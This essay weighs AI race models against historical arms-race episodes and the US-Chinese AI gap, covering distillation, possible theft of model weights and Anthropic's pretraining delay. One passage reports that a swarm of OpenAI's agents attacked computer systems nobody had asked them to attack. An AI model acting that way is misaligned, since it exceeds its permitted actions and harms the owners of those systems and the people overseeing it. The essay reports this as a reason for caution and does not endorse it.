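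Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a second explanation, that success became more certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when the bombs would be ready, and by 1944 the project's cost had reached 0.4 percent of GDP. In the model this is a rise in decisiveness, which usually makes competitors less careful whatever they believe about each other. Nobody can separate its effect from that of the fear of Germany, because both were present in the same years.

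Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this statement to a letter to President Roosevelt, but they cite a *Newsweek* article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died. Einstein's regret suggests that the false belief about Germany may have mattered most by helping to start the race. The race models don't cover that effect because they begin with competitors already racing.

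### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. The US Air Force came to expect hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. A 1959 national intelligence estimate was lower, but still projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

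Declassified estimates support the low figure. In a 1963 estimate held by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts put the total deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers on one site. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the position in summer 1961 lists many suspected areas that turned out to hold no missile sites. It also lists five confirmed or possible sites, two of them in places analysts had not suspected. Analysts had therefore been wrong about where the missiles were as well as how many there were.

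In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird attribute the US overestimate of Soviet missile strength to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, Soviet boasting and the real success of Soviet tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and later admitted he was bluffing. A weaker side that bluffs wants its rival to overestimate it, which is the opposite of hiding a theft.

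In response, the government started funding or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time, by Bird and Bird's count, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 ICBMs. The 1961 correction gave officials a better basis for planning but did not undo the build-up. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare describes how White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned missile force was now too big, since planners had based it on an exaggerated estimate, but his argument had little effect.

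Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the United States chose a risky strategy because it believed it was behind, while the Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and took their time. Their evidence on the American side is mostly the number of missiles, but a government can buy ten times as many missiles and still test each design as thoroughly as before. They also distinguish races to build more of an existing weapon from races to invent a new one. Their model covers only the second kind, and the missile gap was a mixture of both.

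They also treat the episode as a case of private information, which assumes calibrated beliefs. But the 1959 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, so the episode looks more like a case of a leader underestimating its lead. In the false-lead calculation, the laggard gains nothing from that mistake, but Khrushchev may have gained something outside the race. Bird and Bird point out that the corrected estimate exposed his bluff just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head.

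It is also unclear who held the false belief. According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), President Eisenhower had learned from U-2 spy plane photographs that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles. He kept this secret, and his opponents in Congress went on demanding more money for missiles. A race model gives each competitor one belief about the gap, but here the president, the Air Force and Congress each had their own.

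### Sputnik and a president in no hurry

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had a false sense of security until then. They write that it underestimated Soviet progress and gave low priority to the speed of its own satellite programme, until the shock of Sputnik made Eisenhower change course.

The documents that Ryan and Keeley describe do not fit this account well. In September 1954 a senior CIA official, Richard Bissell, judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to put a small satellite into orbit. An official estimate in December 1955 gave 1958 as a possible date for a Soviet satellite, and another in March 1957 gave 1957. CIA officials kept urging haste because being first would bring prestige.

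The army offered to launch a satellite with an existing rocket a year before the navy's Vanguard project, which would not be ready before 1958. Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard, which promised better instruments. The administration wanted to stress science and keep military technology hidden, and it did not want satellites to delay its missiles. It also hoped to establish a right for satellites to pass over any country. Eisenhower said after Sputnik that the programme had never been a race.

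Eisenhower took his time because he saw little value in being first, which a race model would represent as low enmity. A competitor that wrongly believes it is ahead also takes its time, but because it expects to be first anyway. The two look the same to an outside observer, so a lack of hurry alone does not show that a competitor thinks it is ahead.

Ryan and Keeley clear the CIA of an intelligence failure, but they wrote for the agency's own journal, so their conclusion deserves some suspicion. However, the estimates they quote date from before the launch, and they concede that analysts knew what the Soviet Union could do but not when it would do it. Herbert Scoville, who led the CIA's scientific work on the subject, said in 1961 that the agency had guessed right but had not got its message across.

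The public and most of Congress had received no such warning. Their alarm made coming second more politically damaging, so the government changed its priorities even though it had learned little new. A US satellite launch failed in December 1957 and another succeeded early in 1958. The failure may be a sign of haste, though new rockets also fail when they aren't rushed.

### The Soviet bomb

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is the closest historical match to a hidden theft. American analysts did not know how deeply the spies had penetrated the project. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, writes that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its first atomic bomb.

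Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the CIA's estimates became more precise and less accurate.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these.

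The analysts had evidence that should have worried them. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have nearly enough ore, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

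According to Steury, they also judged that the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from spies or captured German scientists. A competitor can therefore wrongly believe it is ahead without ruling out theft, if it is confident that a thief could not use what it took. An AI developer might make a similar mistake if it relied on a rival's shortage of computer chips to hold that rival back.

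Spying also explains only part of the surprise. The date judged most likely, mid-1953, was almost four years too late, and spying sped up the bomb by one or two years. Without it, the bomb might have come in 1950 or 1951.

The false belief ended only when the United States detected the test. On 3 September an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris, which set off the detection system's 112th alert, the first without a natural cause. On 20 September a CIA office was still repeating the estimate of mid-1953, and three days later President Truman announced the test. The debris did not prove that the Soviet Union had stolen information about the bomb. In October a senator asked how the Soviet Union could have found the best method without help, and the CIA's director credited the quality of Soviet science. Part of the real answer came out some months later with the arrest of Klaus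 Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project.

Burr writes that the Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up. The thief in the race model reasons the same way. Their worry was justified, because Truman's announcement of the test helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. American analysts, who had underestimated Soviet progress, also began to overestimate it. In early October the Air Force judged that the Soviet Union could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States, although it had only a handful of usable weapons even at the end of 1951. A victim that discovers its lead was false may thus overcorrect and think the race is closer than it is, which is the more reliably harmful mistake in the false-lead calculation.

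These events support the prediction that a competitor speeds up when it learns that its lead is smaller than it thought. They are weaker evidence about safety because they concern budgets and forecasts, not how carefully anyone handled the weapons. According to Burr, the Soviet bomb also emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, a kind of danger that the race models leave out.

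Emery-Xu and colleagues report that South Africa completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, and they credit the programme's secrecy. The case is weak evidence that secrecy prevented a race, because the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling South Africa nuclear fuel, and neither superpower needed to race a country so far behind.

### How much a few cases can show

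Researchers picked these episodes knowing how they ended. Each is on record because somebody eventually exposed the mistake, so a theft that was never discovered could not be among them. Nobody can use such a sample to estimate how often competitors wrongly believe they are ahead or how long that belief typically lasts. None of these races ended in the kind of disaster the models describe, so they provide little evidence about disaster risk.

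These races are most useful as evidence of what is possible. In one of them, a government with skilled analysts and a strong motive to get the answer right was confidently wrong about its main rival for about three years, and it explained away good evidence to the contrary. A serious competitor will therefore not necessarily notice such an error soon.

AI capabilities may be harder to judge than missile numbers. Satellites and spy planes settled the dispute over the missile gap by photographing launch sites, but photographs can't show what an AI model can do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it.

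### How large the American lead in AI is

American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap vary. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Raschka's count of 93 days between open-weight and proprietary models is also a rough measure of the Chinese lag. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His 6 to 12 months is an upper limit, so it does not contradict the 93 days, but a developer that planned around a 12-month gap would behave very differently from one that planned around three months.

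Politicians have been less exact about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting that the United States is leading China and "all others". They also cite the view that US-associated actors have largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap shared some of these features. If the view they cite is right, American officials may be wrong about how hard China is racing as well as how far behind it is.

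Public comparisons also date a model from its release, and developers can hold models back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. A rival judging Anthropic by its products during that time would have been half a year out of date.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one developer's released models are three months ahead of its rival's. Each may also be holding back models up to six months ahead of its released ones, with every lag equally likely. Even without any theft, the apparent leader could be anywhere from nine months ahead to three months behind, with a one in eight chance of being behind. Each developer can narrow the range somewhat because it knows its own lag, but it has to guess its rival's.

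### Explaining a rival's progress

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Many investors were so surprised that the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. But DeepSeek had previewed R1 two months before its release, and as with Sputnik, the shock was greatest among people who had not followed the rival's announcements.

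DeepSeek's result showed that the gap was smaller than many had thought, but it didn't explain why. OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. In September 2026, as The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

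If Chinese developers mainly rely on distilling American models, they should fall behind when American companies block the practice. If their own research is good, blocking distillation will do much less, and an American developer that expected its lead to grow would be mistaken. American officials made a similar error when they kept underrating Soviet science after 1949.

Distillation also gives a victim of theft an innocent explanation for a rival's sudden progress. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a rival has stolen its model, and that otherwise the rival relies on its own research. It thinks a sudden three-month jump has a 90 percent chance of occurring if the rival stole the model and a 5 percent chance if it did not. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a jump raises the probability of theft to about 15 percent. Now suppose the developer instead assigns a 39 percent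 chance to heavy distillation, which would have a 20 percent chance of producing the jump, and 60 percent to research alone. The same jump then raises the probability of theft to only about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible alternative that makes the jump more likely than ordinary research does will have this effect.

A false lead could still end before the victim worked out the cause. If the thief released a model as good as the victim's, the victim would know that they were level, just as the United States learned of the Soviet bomb from radioactive debris before it learned about Fuchs. The false lead is most likely to survive if the thief uses its copy only internally and releases nothing better than people expect of it. A government programme would find this easier than a company, which would be under commercial pressure to sell its best model.

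### Whether leaders spend their lead on caution

The race models assume that a secure leader gives up speed for caution, and the same idea appears in policy debates. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead on safety when necessary. They doubt that it would, because this depends on the leading government seeing safety as an important goal, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for it.

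In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is nearly half of a 93-day lead, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race this close.

The delay may set Anthropic back by far less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On that measure, Anthropic gave up about 3 percent of a 93-day lead. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment,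 to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop further ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up, so this less conspicuous promise may slow Anthropic more than the other delay does.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably provoke a whistleblower. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns at AI companies were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed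 to be missing.

It is also doubtful that a comfortable lead caused the delay. Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both are reasons to think the technology more dangerous, which would make a developer more careful however far ahead or behind it was. Amodei also wanted companies to slow down together, so that nobody had to sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. A developer that was happy to give up its lead would need such an arrangement less.

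Other statements suggest a reluctance to fall behind. In the second essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to move its competitors towards safer practices, which gives a safety-minded developer another reason to keep its lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A report on pausing AI development, summarised by Fudan University, warns that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

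Anthropic's two delays give some support to the models' assumption that developers take more care when they face less pressure from rivals. The delay of the first Claude was about four times as long as the one in 2026, and it began before the release of ChatGPT set off a commercial race. But these are two decisions by one company, known mainly from its chief executive's own account, and Anthropic had far less revenue to lose the first time.

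RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder, that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind as a result, and that the two American companies are therefore less afraid of Chinese developers catching up. This is speculation, but it describes the behaviour that the race models predict. It would leave both companies vulnerable if a Chinese developer had replaced distillation with theft.

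Lifland recommends something similar as a fallback for the United States. If talks on an international slowdown fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it can without losing. This is close to the leader's rule in the 2013 race model, so a country that followed it while overestimating its lead could lose.

Anthropic is using part of its six weeks to protect model weights, which should make a future theft less likely but cannot undo an earlier one. If a rival stole the current model before November and has kept quiet about it, Anthropic has already lost the lead that it is using for those six weeks.
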